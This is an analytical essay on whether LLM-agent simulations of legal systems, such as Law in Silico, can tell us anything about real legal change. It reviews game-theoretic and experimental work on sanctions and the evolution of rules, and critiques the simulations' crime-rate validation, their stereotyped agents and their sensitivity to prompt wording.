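Milgrom and colleagues assume that everyone would recognise cheating if they saw it. In practice, a buyer may think a delivery was late while the seller and the other buyers think it was fine. Hadfield and Weingast's model, which they apply to the gold rush, the medieval merchants and medieval Iceland, starts from this kind of disagreement. Everyone can see what happened, but people can't punish together unless they agree that it was wrong.

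The model has one seller and two buyers. Occasionally, the seller can save money in a way that makes the goods worthless to one buyer. Buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for one round. An institution, such as a court or a council of elders, publicly announces which acts are wrong but cannot punish anyone.

Suppose the goods are worth 100 to a buyer, the price is 60, and they cost the seller 30 to supply. Profit that comes one round later is worth 80% as much. The seller saves 30 by cheating. If one of the two buyers then boycotts the seller, it loses a profit of 30 in the next round, worth 24 today, so cheating still pays. Cheating stops paying only if both boycott, because the seller then loses 48. To deter cheating, the injured buyer therefore needs help from the other buyer, who hasn't lost anything.

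The second buyer has a selfish reason to help. Suppose each buyer has a one-in-five risk of being cheated in any round. Without deterrence, a buyer makes 20 a round on average, so joining a boycott for one round costs 20. If the institution's judgments always match the buyer's own view of what is wrong, deterrence adds 20 to every later round, which is worth 80 today. If they match in only a share r of cases, the gain is 80r. The buyer should join if

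80r ≥ 20, or r ≥ 0.25

So a buyer can disagree with the institution most of the time and still benefit from supporting it. If the buyer thinks there is only an even chance that the other buyer will join, the institution's judgments have to match the buyer's own in at least half of cases.

A buyer who fails to join a boycott also shows that the institution no longer serves that buyer's interests. The other buyer then gives up on boycotts, and the seller can cheat them both. This is how the model avoids the problem of second-order free riders, who leave punishment to others.

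For punishment to work, the judgments must be public and clear, so that everybody reaches the same view of an act, and stable, so that a buyer who supports them now is protected later. They must also be general enough to cover new cases, and must deal with the problems of everyone whose help is needed. Hadfield and Weingast note that philosophers usually list such qualities as part of the rule of law.

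But the argument gives no reason to protect people whose help isn't needed. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that if two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the rules may leave a peasant unprotected. Similarly, the camps' codes in California protected miners from one another but did nothing for the Native Californians whom settlers drove off the land.

The model also shows only that such an order can last once everyone expects it, not how people come to expect it. In the model, each buyer knows that the boycott fails without them. In a group of a thousand, one absence would hardly matter, so buyers would again be tempted to let others do the punishing.

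### People who choose to be punishable

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would join a group that could punish them. The later experiment in which language models joined or avoided a group with sanctions used almost the same rules, including the same costs and effects of punishment and reward.

Here, twelve people played 30 rounds. In each round, players could keep 20 tokens or contribute them to a common fund, which grew by 60% and was shared equally among everyone in the group they had chosen. Each player then received another 20 tokens, which only members of the group with sanctions could spend on others. If nobody used sanctions, a player earned 52 tokens a round when everybody contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

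*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports that most people at first avoided the group with sanctions. Those who joined contributed a lot and punished free riders harshly, and the punishment was expensive for everyone. Once contributions rose, little punishment was needed, the group became more profitable than the one without sanctions, and nearly everyone moved there.

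The original experiment had only 84 participants. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European cities (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The table shows last-round results for the original and five of the cities.

| | Chose sanctions | Contribution, with sanctions | Contribution, without | Earnings, with sanctions | Earnings, without |
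|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2006 | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 2.1 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

The result met all of the researchers' criteria in five of the seven cities. In Oxford and Warsaw, people with sanctions contributed much more but didn't earn significantly more, probably because of the punishment. At Warsaw's level of contributions, members would have earned about 50.8 without punishment, but they earned 45.8. They still punished in the last round, when it could no longer improve anyone's behaviour, so if they knew the game was ending, they weren't doing it for later gain.

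Gürerk also tested punishments and rewards separately. Punishment alone worked as well as both together, but with rewards alone, cooperation started fairly high and then declined. The Llama agents, by contrast, used far more rewards than punishments and kept cooperating.

In another version, Gürerk told participants how earlier groups had done, and they were less reluctant to join a group with punishment. A language model may start with similar information, since its training data probably include results like these. The Llama agents almost always chose the group with sanctions, so they can hardly have gone through the reluctant phase that people did. A simulation like this could reach the same result as people without going through the same process.

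People also misuse punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that punishing people who cooperate is widespread. The Qwen agents that punished high contributors did the same, though perhaps for different reasons.

### Why bad rules might disappear

Once a group has courts, lawsuits can change its rules. In two papers from 1977, Paul Rubin and George Priest argued that this improves the law even if judges aren't trying to improve it. A bad rule, in their sense, wastes resources, for example by making the party who can't prevent an accident pay for it. It leads to more accidents and larger losses, so people have more reason to fight it in court. Good rules cause fewer disputes, so people mostly leave them alone.

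Suppose a court decides at random whether to replace each rule that people challenge, with a 50% chance of replacing it. If people challenge a bad rule every year and a good rule once every ten years, a bad rule has a 50% chance of being replaced in any year, and a good rule has a 5% chance. If the court always replaces a bad rule with a good one and a good rule with a bad one, a good rule will be in force 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, of the time.

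Higher stakes also make people less likely to settle. Suppose a plaintiff expects a 70% chance of winning 100, the defendant thinks the chance is 50%, and a trial costs each side 15. The plaintiff will accept anything above 55 and the defendant will pay up to 65, so they can settle. If the case is worth 200, the plaintiff wants at least 125 and the defendant will pay at most 115, so they go to court.

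Cheaper lawyers have a similar effect. If a trial over 100 costs each side only 5, the plaintiff wants at least 65 and the defendant will pay at most 55, so they don't settle. Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, predicts that AI will push more disputes to trial in this way and so speed up changes in the law, particularly for accidents and other harms between people who have no contract. AI may also help people write better contracts and so avoid disputes. Courts could slow the changes in the law by raising their fees.

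The main objection to Priest and Rubin is that the people a rule hurts may not be the ones who sue. A rule that costs a million people one dollar each wastes a lot of money, but nobody will go to court over a dollar. A company that gains from the rule has good reason to defend it, and to challenge any better rule that replaces it. Lawsuits then select for rules that suit those who litigate most. Precedent adds a further problem, because every case that upholds a bad rule can make it harder to overturn.

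The same objection applies to the town with a firm and its workers, where the legislator hears only the firm's complaints if the workers never sue. A simulated code may therefore not improve even if lawsuits are steady and the code keeps changing.

### How a rule book grows

Codes also get longer. Researchers have assembled a continuous 268-year history of the Laws of Cricket, the longest for any set of rules. A 2026 analysis found that the rule book has grown exponentially over time but more slowly than the number of matches. New situations keep leading to new rules, but fewer per match as matches accumulate. This fits the long SocioHack runs, in which researchers kept having to add rules to close new loopholes.

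Cricket's rules have also become more specific and more closely connected to one another, sometimes through abrupt changes. The most central rules used to be about how to play and are now about how to officiate. In Hart's terms, the code's emphasis has shifted from primary rules towards secondary ones.

The mining codes may show the same development. The Jackass Gulch code of 1849 had six articles, mostly about the size of a claim and how to keep it. The Kelsey code of 1856 had thirteen, five of them about the recorder or the official record. The codes come from different districts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but longer simulations could be checked for a similar change. If a simulated legislature spends years adding limits on wages and hours and never writes a rule about evidence, records or its own procedure, its code is developing differently from the mining codes.

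### Borrowed law

Many countries received much of their law from abroad, through conquest or by copying it. In 2003, Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared legal institutions in 49 countries, using scores for things such as the quality of the courts, corruption and the risk that the government seizes property. They found that how a country received its law mattered more than whether the law was originally English, French, German or Scandinavian. Legal institutions worked better in countries that had developed their own law, had adapted foreign law to local conditions, or had received foreign law whose basic principles the population already knew.

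Their explanation is that people use a law only if it makes sense in their circumstances. If they don't use it, lawyers and judges get no practice in applying it, and nobody demands improvements. This is plausible, but a comparison of countries can't prove it. Countries that adapted foreign law carefully may have had better administrations to begin with, and the researchers had to judge which countries counted as receptive.

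Hadfield and Weingast give another reason why copying a legal code can fail. They criticize research on the rule of law for usually assuming either a government that can punish people or people who already want to obey. A country that copies a code may have neither, and the code's text doesn't give people a reason to report a breach, join a boycott or accept a verdict against themselves.

The town that starts with three labour laws has also received a code from outside, but under very favourable conditions. The laws match its existing wages, hours and safety spending. The workers run on a model that knows labour law well, so they resemble a population already familiar with the principles. The court applies the code whether or not anyone respects it, and the workers only have to sue. Berkowitz and colleagues would expect a well-received law to produce good results like this town's, which are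 little evidence of whether a code would work among people who found it strange or irrelevant.

To test this, researchers could give the town a code that doesn't fit. Suppose the firm pays workers for each box they pack, but the code sets a minimum hourly wage. Workers could then lose income without the firm clearly breaking any article. A second town could pay workers the same way but start with an empty code. If reception matters among these agents too, the second town should eventually write better rules about pay, unless the first town's legislator notices the failed lawsuits and rewrites the borrowed code just as quickly.

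## What these simulations can show about real legal change

Wang and colleagues hope that simulations like theirs can help test legal theories and support the people who run legal systems, because experiments with real legal systems are often expensive or impossible. Whether the simulations can do this depends on how closely the agents behave like people and on what one wants to learn from them.

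### Three uses of a simulation

A researcher could use the firm-and-workers town to show that disputes over pay can lead to a minimum wage, to explain why Britain introduced one in 1909, or to predict what a higher minimum wage would do next year.

A simulation only has to produce something to show that it is possible, as long as nobody wrote the result into the prompts. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) call this generative sufficiency in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*.

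An explanation needs more evidence, because different processes can produce the same result. Zhao and colleagues quote the example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which give the right products even though most people don't multiply that way. To explain the British law, a researcher would have to state which part of the town stands for which part of Britain in 1909, then use historical records to show that the real parts worked similarly.

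People can sometimes predict what they can't explain. A barometer helps forecast the weather without causing it. If a simulation had correctly forecast the effects of twenty rises in the minimum wage, it would deserve some trust on the next one even if nobody knew why it worked. But no simulation has such a record for a new kind of law, so Zhao and colleagues argue that one needs reason to think the simulation contains the causes that matter in the real society.

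Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar ranking in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests ideas, stronger checks when it is meant to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it informs policy.

### The simulated crime rates

The main evidence that the agents in *Law in Silico* are realistic comes from a separate experiment on crime. Wang and colleagues created 10,000 agents for each of four unnamed countries, two developed (A and B) and two developing (C and D). They drew the agents' age, gender, education, income, drug use and contact with gangs from national statistics. Each agent then read a short scene and chose one of three options.

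In the theft scene, the agent craves luxury and sees a Hermès bag it can't afford in a shop window. It can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. In the assault scene, a stranger in a bar spills beer on the agent, laughs and shoves it. The agent can walk away, call security or hit the stranger with a bottle. In the third scene, somebody offers the agent money for sex. The researchers had no official rates to compare with the results of this scene.

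The table gives rates per 10,000 people. For the simulations, this is simply the number of agents who chose the crime.

| | Official rate | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft** | | | |
| Country A | 135 | 116 | 103 |
| Country B | 157 | 179 | 159 |
| Country C | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Country D | 4 | 28 | 241 |
| **Assault** | | | |
| Country A | 26 | 25 | 1,199 |
| Country B | 17 | 22 | 713 |
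| Country C | 1 | 1 | 3,624 |
| Country D | 3 | 217 | 4,100 |

Of the 16 simulated rates, seven are within a factor of 1.5 of the official figure and six are at least forty times too high. Qwen's assault rate in country A is 0.0025 per person, compared with an official 0.0026, but its rate in country D is 0.0217, compared with 0.0003. Llama's rate in country A is 0.1199.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulated rates largely reflect the real ones, and note that Qwen's errors in countries A, B and C are no larger than about 0.002. An error of that size is small where the real rate is 0.0135, but in country C, where the real rate is 0.0001, it would be about 20 times the real rate. In the two developing countries, a forecast of no crime would have been closer to the official figures than seven of the eight simulated rates. The exception is Qwen's assault rate in country C, which matches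 the official figure exactly and comes from a single agent, an 18-year-old woman who uses drugs.

The researchers attribute the high rates in developing countries to under-recording, since people there may report fewer crimes and the police may register fewer. This surely happens, but it can't explain the size of the gaps. For Qwen's rate in country D to be right, officials would have to record only one assault in 72, and for Llama's, one in nearly 1,400. Country C is also a developing country, so if its records miss most assaults too, Qwen's rate there, which matches the records perfectly, is too low. Under-recording in developing countries also doesn't explain Llama's rates in countries A and B.

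Surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime would make a better comparison, because they include crimes that nobody reported.

### What the agents' choices measure

Even the close matches compare two different quantities. The simulated rate is the share of agents who choose a crime in one tempting scene. The official rate is the number of recorded offences per person per year, which depends on two further things:

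recorded offences per person = tempting situations per year × share who offend each time × share of offences recorded

Suppose people in country A find themselves in a situation like the one in the bar once every ten years, and the police record half of the attacks that follow. If 25 in 10,000 people attack each time, as in Qwen's simulation, the recorded rate would be

0.1 × 0.0025 × 0.5 = 0.000125

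or about 1 per 10,000 people a year. The official rate is 26. Other kinds of assault could make up the difference, but nobody has checked. With other assumptions, the same simulated choices could produce a rate well above or below the official one. So the match is weak evidence that the model understands how people behave in bars, and for the same reason a moderate mismatch would be weak evidence that it doesn't.

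*CrimeMind* (2025), a crime simulation, deals with part of this problem. It uses a theory from criminology in which crime depends on people's routines, and its agents look for targets and estimate the risks in a simulated city. Opportunities for crime are therefore part of the simulation, whereas in *Law in Silico* every agent gets exactly one.

Another problem is that the prompt tells the model to choose the person's "most likely behavior". Suppose everyone in a country has a 2% chance of stealing the bag. A model that followed the prompt would answer that nobody steals it, because each person is most likely to do something else. The simulation would count only the people for whom theft is the most likely choice, so its theft rate could be far from the real one even if the model understood everyone perfectly.

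### Who commits the simulated crimes

In Qwen's detailed results for country A, every theft and assault was committed by the quarter or so of agents who use drugs, and none by the roughly 7,500 who don't. The pattern is the same in the other three countries. Real people who don't use drugs do steal and fight, so the model seems to be relying on a stereotype. Each agent's profile specifies whether it uses drugs, and the model apparently treats this as a sign of what sort of person it is playing.

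This also makes the low crime rate in country C less impressive. The researchers entered a drug-use rate there of 0.00053, or about five people in 10,000. If only drug users offend, the crime rate can hardly be much higher than that. The model could therefore come close to the official figure without any information about theft in country C.

The match for theft in country A may also depend on a mistake. About two thirds of the simulated thieves there were unemployed. Wang and colleagues list the unemployment benefit as 4,138 a month, but the agents who committed assault, most of them also unemployed, had an average annual income of only 5,446. These figures are consistent only if the program used 4,138 as an unemployed agent's income for a whole year. Perhaps the benefit is annual and the table has the wrong label. If the label is right, unemployed agents were told they had a twelfth of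 their proper income, and correcting this might reduce theft and spoil the match.

Wang and colleagues also report that simulated offenders tend to be young, male, poor and less educated, as real offenders do. This pattern is somewhat better evidence of realism than the totals, because it doesn't depend on how often people encounter temptation. But a model that relied on stereotypes would produce the same pattern.

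A more careful study found that a group of agents can behave like a group of people even when the individual agents don't behave like individual people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which people on a network chose in each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours. They tested nine models and continued with the one whose overall cooperation was closest to the human data. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated 37% of the time and the agents 29%, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then levelled off.

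The individual agents and people were much less alike. The standard deviation of cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, the results became more like those of people in some respects, but the players still made decisions differently from people. According to a review in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), most studies that measured variation among LLM agents found less of it than among people.

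This matters for law because a rule often has to deal with a minority. Suppose people in two towns break a rule 10% of the time on average, but in one town everybody breaks it occasionally, while in the other one person in ten always breaks it and the rest never do. A small fine might work in the first town and change nothing in the second, where the offenders may be as persistent as Anchor was in CoordX World. A simulation that gets the average right but makes people too similar could therefore lead lawmakers to choose the wrong law.

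### Six levels of punishment

Wang and colleagues also varied what agents expected to happen to them if they committed the crime. For theft, the levels were:

- **Level 0:** no legal consequences
- **Level 1:** a warning or a small fine
- **Level 2:** a few months in jail and a fine
- **Level 3:** one to two years in prison and a large fine
- **Level 4:** three to seven years in prison and a permanent criminal record
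- **Level 5:** more than seven years in prison, large fines and social exclusion

In country A, crime rose sharply at level 0 and reached zero in all three scenes by level 3. If none of 10,000 agents steals, the underlying rate is very probably below 3 in 10,000. Theft is far more common than that in real countries, even though they imprison thieves.

Research on human deterrence generally finds that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. The experiment can't test this, because its levels don't vary the two separately. A thief at level 3 reads about a prison sentence but isn't given a probability of arrest, and may well assume prison is nearly certain. Real thieves usually expect to get away with it, and few people would steal a handbag if they expected a year in prison.

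Researchers could easily vary the chance of arrest and the severity of punishment separately. Some agents could read that the police catch one thief in a hundred and the sentence is two years, and others that the police catch half of all thieves and the punishment is a small fine. If the long sentence deterred agents much more than the high chance of arrest, the agents would differ from people in a way that matters for almost any criminal law.

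Wang and colleagues compare the crime rate at each of six punishment levels with the rate when no information about punishment is given. In country A, the level with the closest rate tends to resemble the country's actual law, which they count as support for the model. But one of the six levels has to be the closest, and the real penalties cover a range. For selling sex, the researchers describe the law as anything from a fine to a short time in jail, which would fit more than one level. The result would have been more convincing if they had named the expected level for each country before running the simulation.

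### From small disputes to large populations

In the July 2026 version, Wang and colleagues connect the two halves of their work. They calibrate the agents against crime data, let laws develop in small conflicts, and then test how well these laws regulate behaviour in large simulated populations. The addition is sensible because a law that works for three workers may not work for thousands of people.

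However, a good fit with the crime data may not be independent evidence that the agents are realistic. Calibrating a model usually means adjusting it until its output fits known figures. If the researchers did this with the crime data, a good fit shows that the adjustment succeeded. Independent evidence would have to come from data not used in the adjustment. For example, the researchers could calibrate the agents on theft and test them on assault, or calibrate them on two countries and test them on the other two.

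The preprint's results suggest that such a test would be hard to pass. In countries A and B, Llama's theft rates are within 25% of the official ones, but its assault rates are more than forty times the official ones, so someone who checked only theft would have thought the model was ready to use.

Another limitation is that the crime data cover individuals who steal or fight, while the town's laws mostly regulate what a firm pays and how long its employees work. Even if the agents shoplifted at exactly the human rate, we would learn little from this about whether an employer pays for overtime.

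The test may also be too easy if the large populations respond to punishment as the agents in the preprint did. Once a moderate prison sentence brings crime down to zero, any law with such a sentence will look perfect, however badly it is written. The simulation could then distinguish strict laws from mild ones, but it couldn't show whether a law is good.

### What the town leaves out

Every model leaves things out, and a model that included everything would be as hard to understand as the real world. An omission matters only if it could change the conclusion someone wants to draw.

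| Left out | What the town has instead | Conclusion at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | No shared practices that a court can enforce | A court without written laws is useless to workers |
| Precedent | A judge who applies only the written code | A loophole stays open until the legislator meets |
| Organised interests | A legislator with instructions to keep society fair | An adaptive legal system protects weaker people |
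| Judges' own incentives | A fixed probability of 0.7 that a ruling for the workers flips | How corruption affects workers, and what would reduce it |
| Generations | The same firm and workers for four months | The rules would last |
| Rival employers | One firm, which can't fire anyone | Workers do badly without law, and labour laws make them better off |

For anyone interested in labour law, the most serious omission is probably rival employers. Suppose the firm cuts the hourly wage from 30 to 24 while a firm in the next town pays 28. A worker who moves gains 4 an hour, or 640 a month. Unless moving is expensive, the first firm has to raise its wage to nearly 28 or lose its workers, so competition prevents most of the cut without any law. The poor results of the no-law town may therefore be typical only of places with a single employer.

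A minimum wage also can't put anyone in the town out of work, because the designers don't let the firm fire workers. Economists have argued for decades about how many jobs minimum wages destroy, and the simulation can't provide evidence on that question.

Custom and precedent matter most for the town that started with an empty legal code, where the first lawsuits failed because the judge had no article to cite. A jury in a Californian mining camp could have decided such a case by local custom, and a judge in a country with case law could have reasoned from earlier decisions. So the finding that the court did nothing for workers until the legislator acted applies only to courts that rely entirely on written law.

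The fixed probability of corruption leaves out what a judge or a firm has to gain. Suppose a bribe costs 500. A firm would pay it to avoid a judgment of 1,440, but not one of 120. Workers with large claims would then lose, while those with small claims would get honest rulings. In the corruption setting, both groups are equally likely to lose. Because the probability is fixed, the setting also can't show whether higher pay for judges or a right of appeal would help.

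The legislator's prompt instructs it to pursue a fair society. A real firm could pay lobbyists to influence the legislature, and real workers could form a union or vote. Wang and colleagues tested a legislature biased towards one side, but they chose the bias themselves, so the experiment doesn't show which side would gain more influence.

The simulation has no generations, which limits what it can show about whether laws are stable. Everyone in the town saw the disputes that led to its laws. Real laws have to keep working after the people who made them are gone, when nobody remembers the original problem and some of the laws no longer suit the circumstances.

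Most of these omissions barely weaken claims about what is possible. When a simulated firm avoids one rule by finding another way to cut costs, that shows a cat-and-mouse pattern can arise with one employer, no lobbyists and no precedents. But anyone explaining a real labour law, or making predictions about a future one, would have to account for nearly everything in the table.

### How much the wording matters

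The results of a simulation with LLM agents can also depend on details that have nothing to do with society. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers described every agent as strategic and wanting to maximise its payoff, and changed only the format of the description, from a plain paragraph to a bulleted list.

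| Model | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 percentage points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 |

With GPT-5.2, agents with the bulleted description cooperated far less. Someone who had used only one format might have concluded from thirty consistent runs that strategic agents learn to cooperate, or that they don't, depending on the format. Repeating the same simulation doesn't reveal this problem. Other details, such as how the program displayed the history of the game, had much smaller effects.

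The firm-and-workers town ran on a DeepSeek model, so the last row is slightly reassuring, though it comes from a different task and probably a different version of the model. Wang and colleagues don't report any runs of the town with reworded prompts or another model. Ye and colleagues respond to the objection that such checks are too expensive by saying that researchers can concentrate on the details most likely to affect their claim. In a town this small, rerunning the simulation with reworded prompts would cost little, and it would show how much the results depend on the wording, which the spread between the six runs doesn't measure.

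Ye and colleagues also consider the objection that no amount of checking can turn LLM agents into evidence about people, so researchers should use them only to generate hypotheses. They reply that a result that survives many changes deserves more weight than one that doesn't, even if it remains weaker than evidence from human subjects. This seems right, but stability isn't enough, because if all the models learned the same stereotype about drug users, it would survive every change of format.

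Poor validation is common in this field. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, found that many studies test only whether the agents seem believable, and that even the most rigorous validation falls short. According to Zhao and colleagues, believability was the main test in 22 of the 35 studies in that review. *Law in Silico* does better than most because it compares its agents with official figures and reports the large misses along with the matches, so others can check its conclusion.

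The firm-and-workers town has had no such comparison. The difference in results between its settings shows what happens in the program when the designers add a legal system. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating much larger populations, explicitly describes its own comparisons as contrasts within the simulation that need outside evidence before they can support claims about real causes.

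### The best case for simulating law

The strongest argument for these simulations is that other ways to study the effects of courts are so limited. No government will remove the courts from half its towns as an experiment. Historians can study places that lacked courts, but those places also differed from others in many other ways. In a simulation, a researcher can change only the court and run the same four months again.

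Lettieri and Pica (2025), in *From minds to law*, make a broader case for simulations of this type, including older ones without language models. Law depends on how individual decisions add up to collective behaviour, and they argue that sociology, psychology and legal scholarship can't trace that process reliably on their own. Simulated societies let researchers state an assumption about how people decide and see what group behaviour results.

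In older simulations, the programmer had to write every rule that an agent could follow, so a firm could exploit only the loopholes that somebody had already thought of. With a language model, the firm in *Law in Silico* could describe any action in its own words, and it came up with bonuses to divide the strikers. The idea may have come from labour history, but the researchers didn't have to think of it.

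Searching draft laws for loopholes, which Liu and colleagues also suggest, is therefore a particularly good use of these simulations. A lawyer can check each loophole against the text of the law, so it doesn't matter whether the agent thinks like a real employer. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) similarly uses simulated litigation to find ways to exploit the rules of legal procedure. Such a search can't show that a law has no loopholes, or how often firms would use the ones it finds.

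Simulations can also start from real cases. The system in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real disputes and lets researchers vary the mediator's expertise and the parties' strategies. Its simulations produced patterns that fit sociological theories, such as group polarization. The model's training data may have included these theories, so comparing the simulated outcomes with those of the real disputes would give better evidence.

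Prediction is the most ambitious use and the easiest to test fairly. Researchers could choose several places that are about to raise their minimum wage, publish the simulation's forecasts for wages, hours and lawsuits, and wait a year. The model couldn't have learned the outcomes in training, because they wouldn't have happened yet. The forecasts would have to beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that nothing changes or that the new law has the same effect as the last one. In countries C and D, the crime simulations mostly did worse than a forecast of zero.
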